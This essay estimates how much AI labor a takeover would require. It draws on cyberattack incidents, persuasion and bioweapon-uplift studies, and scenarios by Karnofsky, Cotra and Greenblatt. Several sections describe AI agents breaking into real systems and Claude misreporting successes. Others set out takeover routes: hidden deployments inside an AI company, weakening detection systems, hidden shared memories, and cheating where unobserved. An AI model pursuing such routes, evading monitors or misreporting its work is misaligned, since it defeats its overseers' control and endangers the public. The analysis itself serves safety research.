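The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured something closer to the minimum labor a cyberattack needs. It built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later test.

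If each attempt counts as 20 hours of work, a completed attack took about 67 hours on average at the first success rate and 33 hours at the second. Even at the lower rate, ten independent attempts would take a tenth of a worker-year and have a 97% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no active defenders, who might have noticed a failed attempt and blocked the next one.

The 12 worker-years spent on Hugging Face are more than a thousand times the 20 hours for the simulation. The difference is partly due to wasted effort and partly because the agents had to find their own way into a real company's systems, whereas the designers of a simulation make sure that a way in exists. A typical break-in by a capable and well-organized AI would probably take an amount of labor between these two figures.

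In a third case, people directed the AI. In late 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against roughly 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed 80 to 90% of the work to Claude, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. At those shares, ten operators could do the work of 50 to 100 people working without AI. Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not had, so the operators had more to check.

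The estimate comes from Anthropic and gives the share of the work AI did, not the amount. AI companies are the main source on this subject, and Bengio and colleagues also draw on these companies' security analyses when they report that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. The remaining 10 to 20% of the work matters a great deal for a misaligned AI, because the AI would have to choose its own targets and decide when to go ahead. The agents in the Hugging Face incident made such decisions without people, but often badly.

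### Why one break-in is far from control

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Newsbeast reports that Hugging Face detected them after three days, needed many hours to remove them, and had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. The attack was serious, but Hugging Face's staff never lost control of the company and could still disconnect machines, replace them and call the police. A takeover would have to leave people unable to do these things.

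A takeover attempt would also involve many organizations. Suppose an AI had to break into 10,000 of them. At 12 worker-years each, this would take 120,000 worker-years. At 67 hours each, it would take only 335 worker-years. Flaws shared by many organizations would reduce the total further if defenders were slow to repair them. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, only days after it began, and OpenAI told the maker of one of the affected programs about a flaw the agents had used. Multiplying the labor for one break-in by the number of organizations could therefore give a figure that is much too high or much too low. Some of the organizations that would matter most, such as armies and power companies, also keep important systems off the internet and have people operating them.

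One reply is that an AI would not need to break into many organizations if it controlled the right one. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, argues this as a personal view. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the route she describes, agents would set up a hidden deployment on the AI company's own computers, bring newer and more capable models into the group, and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would meanwhile hand over more and more of its work to these models, until the group controlled the company and the development of future AI. Governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems by then. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the first step, the hidden deployment, within about six months.

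On this route, a small group could start the takeover, and the company would supply the chips and additional workers without knowing what they were for. Much depends on how long the group could stay hidden. OpenAI's timeline gives some evidence that agents can stay hidden and some that they get noticed. The first message from one agent to others dates from May 12, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. Yet the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know that the message board existed. The agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19, and an alert the same day led to their discovery.

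Cotra points out that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, so a more careful group might have lasted longer, though it might also have had to be smaller. On July 4, the agents' constant activity caused an outage in the software they used to communicate, and OpenAI's response wiped out their first message board. A larger workforce can do more but also leaves more traces, so an AI that needs secrecy might not want the largest one it could get.

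### Persuading a hundred million people

Researchers have measured persuasion much more carefully than hacking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The typical persuasive conversation had six replies and lasted 14 minutes.

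The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. Many of the persuaders competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, the ordinary workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 14. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

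In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This suggests that the AI's advantage extends to changing behavior as well as opinions, although the stakes were very small.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speeds and lengths, its advantage over the debaters, who had by then received coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero. An AI can therefore be more persuasive than an expert by writing more, even if its writing is no more persuasive word for word.

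Persuading a large population would take a lot of labor by human standards. Talking to each of 100 million people for ten minutes would take about 16.7 million hours, or 8,300 worker-years. Finishing within a month would take about 100,000 people working full-time.

An AI would need much less than this, because the other person spends most of the ten minutes reading and typing. Such a conversation usually lasted somewhat longer than ten minutes, but six replies of 294 words each come to only about 2,400 tokens. A hundred million such conversations would take 240 billion tokens, a little over 1% of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's models wrote in one day in 2025. At the median rate of 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, that is about 350 worker-years rather than 8,300. The true figure would be higher, since this leaves out any hidden reasoning and reading the other person's messages, but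 computing power would still hardly limit such a campaign.

People's attention would be harder to obtain. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who had chosen to take part, whereas most people ignore strangers who want to discuss politics for ten minutes. Messaging services also verify their users and can block accounts that seem to be part of a campaign. Rival campaigns might have equally persuasive AI.

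The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the opinion experiments, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. To keep people's support, an AI would probably have to keep talking to them. Monthly conversations with 100 million people would take 100,000 worker-years a year measured by elapsed time, or about 4,200 measured by tokens. It is not known whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect or whether people would tire of them.

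Persuading a few dozen officials would take almost no labor. An AI that spent 100 hours preparing for and talking to each of 40 officials would use 4,000 hours, or two worker-years. If so few people control an important decision, labor is not an obstacle. But the experiments are weak evidence that this would work. An average shift of 14 points on a policy question is very different from persuading an official to give up power, and advisers, rivals and laws constrain what officials can do. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller with participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less. Talking to officials may need the least labor of any route to power, but it depends on a level of persuasive ability that nobody has measured.

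### Weapons and the need for hands

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them were building and running enormous plants, so it is misleading to convert the whole workforce into AI labor. At the median rate, 125,000 human-equivalent workers would need about 8,300 H100-equivalents, a small part of what a large AI developer has. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, employed a few thousand people and accounted for about 4% of the project's cost. AI could have done much of the laboratory's calculation and planning, and some of the administration elsewhere, but not the physical construction.

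Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that expected an apocalyptic war and tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had around 10,000 members in Japan, including some trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its attempted biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, but the sect had planned to kill far more people and overthrow the state.

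The two headcounts don't show how many workers a weapon requires, since the weapons were quite different. The Manhattan Project also had the support of a government and large industrial companies, while Aum had to work in secret. A misaligned AI might be a far better scientist than anyone in Aum, but it would also need to work in secret. Aum's failures suggest that money and educated members do not easily make up for a lack of practical experience.

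More recent evidence comes from tests of whether AI can make up for inexperience. Bengio and colleagues note that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests mostly examine what a model knows. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models, which ran without some of their usual safety filters.

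The AI made no clear difference to how many people finished. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it in a survey. The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so the trial used about 22,600 hours of human work, or 11 worker-years, for nine completions.

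With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further in most of the intermediate steps. These results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but probably not with a very large one.

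On the one task with enough successes to analyze, participants who used the models more did not succeed more often. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody do a procedure teaches things that written instructions do not. If hands-on skill limits the work, a thousand AI advisers would not help a novice much more than one would.

Novices were also limited by their lack of knowledge. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analyzing genetic sequences, and novices were poorly placed to notice. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. An AI would also not have to rely on novices. It might pay or deceive trained people, who could judge its advice and already have the practical skills, or it might use automated laboratories. Either would reduce the time that physical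 work takes. But trained people may ask what the work is for, and laboratories and their suppliers have rules about whom they serve.

Extra chips can therefore do less for weapons work than for hacking and mass persuasion. Ten times as many AI workers can search ten times as much software for flaws or hold ten times as many conversations. They can also plan ten times as many experiments, but somebody still has to carry out those experiments, which may be most of the labor.

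### How good the evidence on loss of control is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that an AI would need to escape human control. The eight properties included persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three reviewers independently rated whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment.

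They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence for it exists but has serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely. The evidence on deception was the broadest. They found only two studies on autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions, so they called that evidence speculative. This gap matters for estimates of labor because if an AI cannot copy itself to other computers, its workforce is limited to the copies that its developer and users run.

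None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. The Hugging Face incident is stronger on this point because the agents attacked a real company's systems, though during a test and with reduced safeguards. The review excludes the incident because it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also did not model how the eight properties would work together, and a takeover would probably need several of them at once. They warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. Directly measuring how much labor a takeover requires would pose the same problem.

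## The argument that AIs would win by outnumbering people

The argument that a few copies would be enough assumes an AI that is far better than people at something important. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumes less about AI systems' abilities, only that they can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Karnofsky also assumes that people, "for some weird reason", keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them, because he wants to ask whether AIs could win before asking whether they would try. He thinks there would be so many AIs that they could win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

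### Where several hundred million copies come from

Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a short time, and Karnofsky's number depends on this difference. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts the cost of human-level AI partly from estimates of how much computation the brain does. He assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second.

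10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

The developer could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year each with the same amount of computation it used to train the system. If training had taken a year, the same chips could run all of these copies at once. If it had taken four months, the developer must have had three times as many chips, and could run about 900 million copies at once.

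Karnofsky writes that this population would be over 1,000 times as large as the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times as large as the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% as large as the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The last figure understates how much work the copies could do, because a copy that runs all day at human speed does three eight-hour days of work. At that rate, 317 million copies would do the daily work of about 950 million people, or 19% of the working-age population.

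Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. Copies with the skills of well-paid scientists, programmers and traders could earn money that they or their owners could use to rent more chips. The copies could also find ways to run AI more efficiently, so that more of them fit on the same chips. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

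Karnofsky expects that the AIs would first need an "AI headquarters", a property they control where they are safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or a government might grant it. He thinks a fairly modest property could house a huge population. With 2025 chips, however, the property would have to be quite large, because ten million AI workers would need about 690,000 H100-equivalents at the median rate, or 40% of what OpenAI had at the end of that year. The site would also still depend on power plants and chip factories that people run.

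### How the inputs have held up

Karnofsky's assumption about how much compute an AI worker needs looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 10^25 operations a day would support 7 million workers. That implies about 5 × 10^13 operations a second per worker over an eight-hour day, which is half of what Karnofsky assumed. The agreement may be partly luck, since Epoch AI's interval is so wide.

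His figure for training, 10^30 operations, is much further from anything developers have done. At 2021 prices, that much computation would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. If chips worked as fast as Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's inference, doing it in a year would take about 130 million H100-equivalents, more than six times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

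In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt put GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10^23 operations and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many, or roughly 3 × 10^26. Dividing that by Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run one copy for a year gives about 95,000 copies. That is about as many as a large company has employees, and roughly 1/3,000 of the number Karnofsky expected.

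A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence contains a similar calculation for GPT-4. It assumes that OpenAI trained the model with 3 × 10^25 operations over four months, or about 3 × 10^18 a second. If the model needs 10^12 operations per token, the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

The post also explains why the number of copies should grow as models get larger. Suppose each generation has ten times as many weights as the last and learns from ten times as much text. Training takes 100 times as much compute, because ten times the text goes through a model ten times the size, but running the model takes only ten times as much compute per token. The chips that trained the new model can therefore handle ten times as many tasks as before, which would mean millions for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6. If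 GPT-6 were as good at AI research as OpenAI's average researcher, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds of people to the equivalent of tens of millions.

GPT-5 exceeded this forecast, though for different reasons than the post gave. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough to run about 22 million tasks at once at ten tokens a second, compared with the 3 million that the tenfold rule implies. The rule called for ten times more operations per token than the post assumed for GPT-4, but GPT-5 seems to need fewer. The extra capacity came from needing fewer operations per token and from the large number of chips that OpenAI uses to serve its customers. Greenblatt notes that prices have also changed little, from about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 to about $50 for Mythos. He thinks developers have kept models relatively small partly to train them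 faster and learn from more attempts.

A task running at ten tokens a second would match one worker only if each token were worth 0.1 seconds of an expert's thought, as the post imagines for a future model. GPT-5 needs many more tokens to do the same work, so 22 million such tasks amount to only 7 million workers in Epoch AI's median estimate.

Developers now own far more chips than one training run takes, so the total stock is a better guide to the number of workers than the size of a training run. At the median rate, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could run 240 million workers, about a quarter of the 950 million workers that Karnofsky's copies would equal. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for agents, it would reach his figure around the end of 2026, ten years before his date. But this capacity belongs to many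 companies, while Karnofsky assumed that one company would control it all. He also assumed that the copies could do everything a remote worker does, which the models of 2025 could not.

### Fewer copies at higher speed

AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast, reaches similar amounts of labor with far fewer copies. In the scenario, an invented company called OpenBrain has 50,000 reliable agents in September 2026 that think 15 times as fast as a person. By October 2027, it has 330,000 superhuman AI researchers that think 57 times as fast as a person.

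To convert these figures into workers, one multiplies copies by speed, then by three because the copies work around the clock.

| Date in the scenario | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 50,000 | 15 times | 2.25 million |
| October 2027 | 330,000 | 57 times | 56 million |

The second figure probably understates what the copies could do, because it counts a superhuman researcher as an ordinary one working quickly. Even so, it is only about 1% of the world's working-age population. OpenBrain's copies would greatly outnumber AI researchers, but not people in general.

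AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that a company could run on just 5% of its computing power, with 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers and each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 1,000 engineers would have 30,000 agents doing the work of 900,000 excellent programmers, or 2.7 million if the agents worked around the clock. The definition covers only the coding involved in AI research, so these agents might be unable to choose which experiments to run.

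Real research organizations were much less automated when the scenario's first date arrived. OpenAI (2026) reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. At that ratio, 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 3,100 agents, each running eight hours a day. The ratio measures only running time, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth more or less than an hour of a researcher's. It is rising fast, and was still below 1 before June. But most of the millions of digital workers that OpenAI's chips could support were probably working for its customers, on millions of separate tasks.

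### Whether a takeover needs such numbers

Karnofsky argues that several hundred million human-level copies would be enough, but he doesn't say that fewer would fail. In an appendix, he considers a world in which people deliberately give human-level AI only a tiny part of the available computing power. He thinks this could be dangerous too, because a single AI that got free could make money, find human allies and rent the unused hardware. In that scenario, the attempt would start with one copy, but a huge number would be running before it succeeded.

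It is harder to find someone who claims that a takeover would require large numbers of AIs. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the objection that AI would need a civilization, but doesn't name anyone who makes it. The closest thing to a defense of the claim is *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It argues that whether AIs could take over "probably depends how much total cognitive labor they represent". It says AIs that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over, while AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. These cases are so far apart that they do little to narrow down how much labor a takeover would need.

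The reasoning is that people owe most of their power to society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American relies on other people's discoveries and on institutions that let millions of people work together. Somebody twice as clever as everyone else would not get technology twice as good. AI Impacts therefore expects that an AI somewhat smarter than a person could do far less than a whole society. Its example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even with von Neumann's help.

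Most of that work was physical, so the example exaggerates the thinking involved. AI Impacts also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing society's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating, so they might not need to repeat the work of past generations. This leaves a narrower claim, that AIs only somewhat smarter than people would need to be very numerous to get far ahead of everyone else quickly. That claim does not apply to the much more capable AI that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

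### Whether the copies would act together

A hundred million AI copies could act together as an army only if they shared a goal and could coordinate. Karnofsky assumes both, and says little about how they would coordinate except that there seem to be many ways, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

Copies of one model may want the same things because they have the same weights, but each may want them only for itself. Two copies that each want a high score on their own task have little reason to cooperate. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents joined one attack, but one group also blocked another's work. Copies could also differ if developers trained them further for different jobs.

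A full economy would have many models as well as many copies. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra avoids this difficulty by imagining a single model, "Alex", whose copies do research across all of science and technology. She calls this a simplification and expects more specialization and division of labor between different models.

Greenblatt gives reasons why different models might still have a lot in common. Developers train new models on data from old ones, which can pass on traits unintentionally. He says Google DeepMind found that its models were "very depressed" and kept lamenting their failures. The trait came from data used in an early stage of training, and it remained after the company removed every example that looked like depression. He adds that companies might let their AIs share a memory that people cannot read, or trade such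 memories with other companies, which would give the AIs a private way to communicate.

The story about depression is decent evidence that a trait can spread through one company's models, but much weaker evidence that a wish to take power would spread across companies. Patel raised this objection in the interview, saying he could see why thousands of agents trained to work as a team would be loyal to that team, but not why "billions of different instances" from rival companies would join an uprising.

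Coordination also takes labor. A manager who suddenly got a million new employees would need job descriptions, a hierarchy and some way to stop them from duplicating each other's work. AIs could do most of this themselves, and research may be easier to divide than other work. Still, some of the several hundred million copies would be administrators, and a larger population might need more of them.

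### Whom the copies are working for

Developers would run hundreds of millions of copies because customers paid for them, so nearly all of the copies would be doing customers' work. AI Impacts argues that the share of AI labor spent on seizing power could therefore be very small. Some AIs would not pursue goals at all, and those that did would mostly do what people had asked of them. Their output would go to customers and the revenue to their owners. If OpenAI's 7 million digital workers in 2025 had diverted 1% of their work to other ends, that would have equaled the labor of 70,000 people, though a supervisor might have noticed the missing work.

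A later essay from AI Impacts calls a flood of new cognitive labor "actively great" on its own. Its greater concern is that the flood would arrive together with other changes, including the new workers' unknown values.

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs mostly behave well until they see a real chance of winning, and this good behavior allows their numbers to grow. The share of AI labor that goes to the takeover could therefore stay close to zero for years and then rise suddenly. If so, we could learn little about how much labor would go to an attempt by measuring how much is misused today.

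That depends on how well people can supervise the work in the meantime. In Cotra's scenario, people keep rewarding the copies for good results but understand less and less of how they get them, because the copies are transforming technology so fast. She assumes that the company takes only basic safety precautions and never pauses, though she says this is to simplify the discussion, not because she believes it. A company that checked more carefully, or gave its AIs less important work, would keep control of more of the labor.

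### Rival states, other AIs and warning signs

Karnofsky's scenario includes little about how governments would react, and they would be very unlikely to ignore a company with 300 million AI workers. The first developer of human-level AI might lead its rivals by only six months to two years. A rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the system, and the developer's own government might take over the project. Many of the copies' inventions would also need factories, trials and official approval before they were useful, which could take longer than the lead lasted.

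This rivalry could help a takeover as well as hinder it. A government that feared attack might build heavily protected AI research sites with their own power supplies, giving AIs the headquarters that Karnofsky thinks they would need. A state that was behind might rush out its own system with less attention to safety.

In reply to the hope for a balance of power among AIs, Karnofsky says that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans", whichever company or country the AIs belong to. This is right only if the AIs coordinate. Suppose three developers each ran a third of the 950 million AI workers and only one developer's copies rebelled. The rebels would do the work of 317 million people, and would face the human population as well as AIs doing the work of 633 million.

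Karnofsky's argument is more persuasive for particular fields than for the whole world. He suggests that AIs could greatly outnumber the people who work on cybersecurity, and most other people could not help those workers. AIs would not need to match the working-age population if they could outnumber the few people able to stop them. But this again requires that the AIs helping those people either join the takeover attempt or are too few to matter.

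He expects some warning signs, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubts that they would lead people to act in time, since revolutions also turn into open fighting very quickly. Patel was more hopeful, and thought that if an AI killed a thousand people to raise a company's quarterly profits, society would insist on a solution before going any further. Greenblatt replied that the United States and China might each keep going for fear of the other, especially if incidents became rarer but worse. Developers might also train away the behavior they had seen without removing its cause, and believe they had solved the problem.

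### Greenblatt's scenario

Greenblatt described a more recent version of the same argument to Dwarkesh Patel, and explained why the copies would rebel. In his scenario, AIs cheat to get high scores in training. Developers punish the cheating they find, which teaches the AIs partly to behave well and partly to cheat where nobody will notice. Meanwhile, companies put the AIs to work throughout the economy, in large teams, on technology that people find hard to understand. Some teams learn to cheat together. Eventually one AI tries to take control, and the others decide that "now is a good time to jump in."

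Greenblatt did not say how many copies this would take. He spoke only of "a bajillion really smart AIs", while Patel mentioned billions of instances and tens of billions of superintelligences. In Greenblatt's scenario, the AIs are numerous because companies have already deployed them everywhere in the course of ordinary business, including in robots. By then they are also much more capable than Karnofsky's copies, so it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to numbers. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover of any kind by 2040 at around 35 or 40%, and Patel remained unconvinced that one was very likely.

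Greenblatt also mentioned a version in which fewer AIs would have to coordinate. The AIs that a company uses to align its next model could give that model their own goals instead of the company's. Only those AIs would need to be in on the plan, and the company would later supply the large number of misaligned AIs by deploying the new model as usual.

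## Whether more copies can make up for less ability

The more capable each copy is, the fewer copies a takeover would need. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind copies so capable that a few are enough. Karnofsky considers several hundred million copies that are much less capable, at human level. With even less capable copies, perhaps no number would be enough, because some necessary step would be beyond all of them, just as a million people who know no Russian couldn't translate a Russian novel by tomorrow.

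Nobody has measured how far more copies could make up for less ability in a takeover, but researchers can estimate it for some of the many kinds of work a takeover would involve.

Extra copies help most with work that divides into parts one copy can do alone, such as holding conversations or sorting through documents. Ten times as many copies then do about ten times as much. Extra copies also help with problems that a copy rarely solves, as long as solutions are easy to recognize. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so 500 copies succeed if just one of them finds a valid proof. Extra copies are much less useful when each step depends on the one before it, or when bad work is hard to tell from good work. Strategy tends to have both problems, since it is hard to test a plan for the whole world before carrying it out.

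### Steps that have to wait for each other

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same is true of workers. If a fraction s of a project has to happen in sequence and N equal workers share the rest, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

With s at 5%, ten workers are about 7 times as fast as one, a hundred are 17 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. No workforce can be more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5% takes as long as it does for one worker.

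Steps that must happen in sequence severely limit how much extra copies can speed up a large project. Suppose a takeover depended on 1,000 worker-years of research, of which 5%, or 50 worker-years, had to happen in sequence. A copy working around the clock at human speed would need more than 11 years for that part, and adding a million copies would not shorten it. A copy that thought 50 times as fast would need less than three months, if the steps involved only thinking and no waiting for experiments. One very fast copy can therefore be worth more than the same amount of labor spread over many slow ones. A more capable copy might also find a route with fewer steps. The 5% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure for a takeover.

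### Repeated tries

Suppose instead that each copy tries the same problem independently and has a small chance p of solving it. If a reliable check can pick out a correct answer, the chance that N copies together solve the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, 500 copies have about a 99% chance.

This model is the most favorable to large numbers of copies, but it depends heavily on the tries being independent. Copies of one AI have the same weights and tend to have the same blind spots. A 1% success rate could mean that the AI solves each problem about once in a hundred tries, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99. In the second case, 500 tries are no better than one.

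Many steps in a takeover would also carry a risk of discovery. Suppose each try succeeds with probability q, ends the attempt with probability d because somebody notices and responds, and otherwise changes nothing, so the AI can try again. If the AI keeps trying until one of the first two outcomes happens, its overall chance of success is q ÷ (q + d). If q is 1% and d is 5%, that chance is about 17%.

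| Chance that one try succeeds | Tries needed for a 99% chance of success, with no risk of discovery | Overall chance if each try also has a 5% chance of ending the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 67% |
| 1% | about 460 | 17% |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | 2% |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | 0.2% |

In the middle column, an AI can make up for a tenfold loss of ability with ten times as many copies, but in the last column no number of copies is enough. More copies end the attempt sooner but don't change its likely outcome. Greater ability does change the likely outcome, by raising q or lowering d. If the AI with a 1% chance of success per try could reduce its risk of discovery from 5% to 0.1% per try, its overall chance of success would rise from 17% to 91%.

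The last model assumes that defenders respond before the next try. If 500 copies tried at the same moment, at least one would almost certainly succeed, but about 25 would alert somebody. The extra copies would then help only if defenders could not undo the success. Defenders can usually undo a single break-in, as Hugging Face did when it removed the agents and rebuilt part of its systems.

### What teams of agents gain from numbers

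None of these formulas includes the overhead of working together. Developers now often run AI agents in teams, and researchers have begun to measure how results change as the teams grow.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of number of agents with ability, in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 12 tasks ranging from writing fast code for chips to formalizing mathematics. Each agent had 12 hours, and an automatic scorer graded every submission. When agents worked alone, the best result improved quickly at first as more were added, then leveled off. Fifty agents achieved between 81 and 100% of the gain that a hundred did.

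Ten teams of ten agents, each sharing discoveries on its own message board, beat a hundred lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. But one team of a hundred scored lower than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. On two of those tasks, it did worse than the best of a hundred lone agents. The researchers suggest that large groups tend to settle on one approach, while separate teams explore several.

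They also offer a formula to explain why the gains from repeated tries level off. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N tries averages roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. That is about 3.7 for a thousand tries and 5.3 for a million, so a thousand times as many tries improves the best result by only about 1.5 standard deviations. By the same formula, if a better model raised the average score by that much without changing the spread, a thousand copies of it would match a million copies of the weaker model. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at around a hundred agents, and the formula correctly predicted whether teams would beat lone agents on only 9 of the 12 tasks.

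Many copies of a weak model sometimes beat a few copies of a stronger one. On formalizing mathematics, 80 Qwen agents in eight teams scored 52.0 out of 100, while five agents running OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.9 at the same total cost. The Qwen teams won this kind of comparison on four of eight tasks.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which more agents did not make up for less ability in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They used ProgramBench, a test in which agents must rebuild a program using only its manual and a working version whose code they can't read. Of the three related models they tested, Sol was the strongest, Terra came next and Luna was the cheapest. A Terra agent leading a team of Luna workers scored 10.3% below a single Sol agent. When a Sol agent led Luna workers and had them write the code, the team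 did worse than Sol alone and cost more. The lead had to build on the workers' code, so their mistakes became part of the program.

Luna workers were useful for exploring how the original program behaved and reporting back to a Sol lead. Two of them raised the score by 3.2% over Sol alone, and sixteen raised it by 7.1%. When the workers wrote or tested code, the gains stopped at about four workers. So a capable AI might make good use of many weaker helpers to gather information, but the group would still need a capable AI in charge. Teams made up entirely of Sol agents also outperformed a single Sol agent, at three to seven times the cost.

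Larger teams have made further progress on the same test, though slowly. *Agensh* (2026), which describes a system that lets agents organize themselves without a manager, reports results for the five hardest ProgramBench tasks. In six hours, one Sol agent passed 19% of the final tests on average, and 128 agents passed 29%. On one task, 1,024 agents raised the pass rate from 34% to 55%. A thousandfold increase in labor less than doubled the score, although a higher score on a hard task may be worth a lot. The largest of these runs used only about 3 worker-years of labor, if one copy equals roughly one worker.

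Extra agents can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations, with the same total computing budget for both. Teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, where agents could look into different aspects of a company at once. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, they did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team split these three steps among different agents and used up its computing budget on messages between them.

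Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a set of tasks alone. This rule is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results. But it suggests that extra copies help most on tasks that a single copy often fails but has some chance of completing.

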